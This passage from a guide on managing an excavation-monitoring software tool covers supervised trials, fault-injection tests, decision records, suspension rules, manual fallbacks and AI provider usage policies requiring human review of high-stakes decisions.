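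The excavation monitor shouldn't have a fully silent trial, because a correct warning could save the crew. Instead, an engineer who isn't responsible for the schedule can read its warnings every day and close the excavation if necessary, while the site keeps using its existing instruments and triggers. The firm can use a copy of the data to test how the software responds to faults. For example, it could add 2 mm a day to one wall's readings and count the days until a warning. It could also remove a sensor's readings, in which case the software should show that data is missing and not leave the last green result on the screen.

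Each decision needs a short record of the output, the evidence, the action and the person responsible. An entry might read, "14:10, forecast 31 mm by Friday, survey 36 mm today, excavation closed, J. Patel." This applies when people follow the model as well as when they overrule it.

Anyone should be able to suspend a tool, but only the decision owner should reinstate it, after someone independent has checked the fault. While the excavation monitor is suspended, the site can't rely on its all-clears but can still use its warnings to keep people out. The firm also needs a fallback that works whenever a tool is suspended. If the surveyors have returned their equipment to the hire company, the site can't take manual readings and should stop digging until it can. Taking a set of readings by hand once a month would reveal such a problem before the fallback is needed.

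A tool built on a general-purpose language model must also comply with the provider's terms. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, employment and safety components of products. Anthropic's policy that year required a qualified professional to review certain consumer uses, such as legal and medical advice. That requirement would not cover a contractor's internal excavation monitor. A firm could meet a human-review requirement by assigning an engineer who sees only the model's forecast, so the firm's own rule should still require independent evidence before the crew re-enters the excavation.
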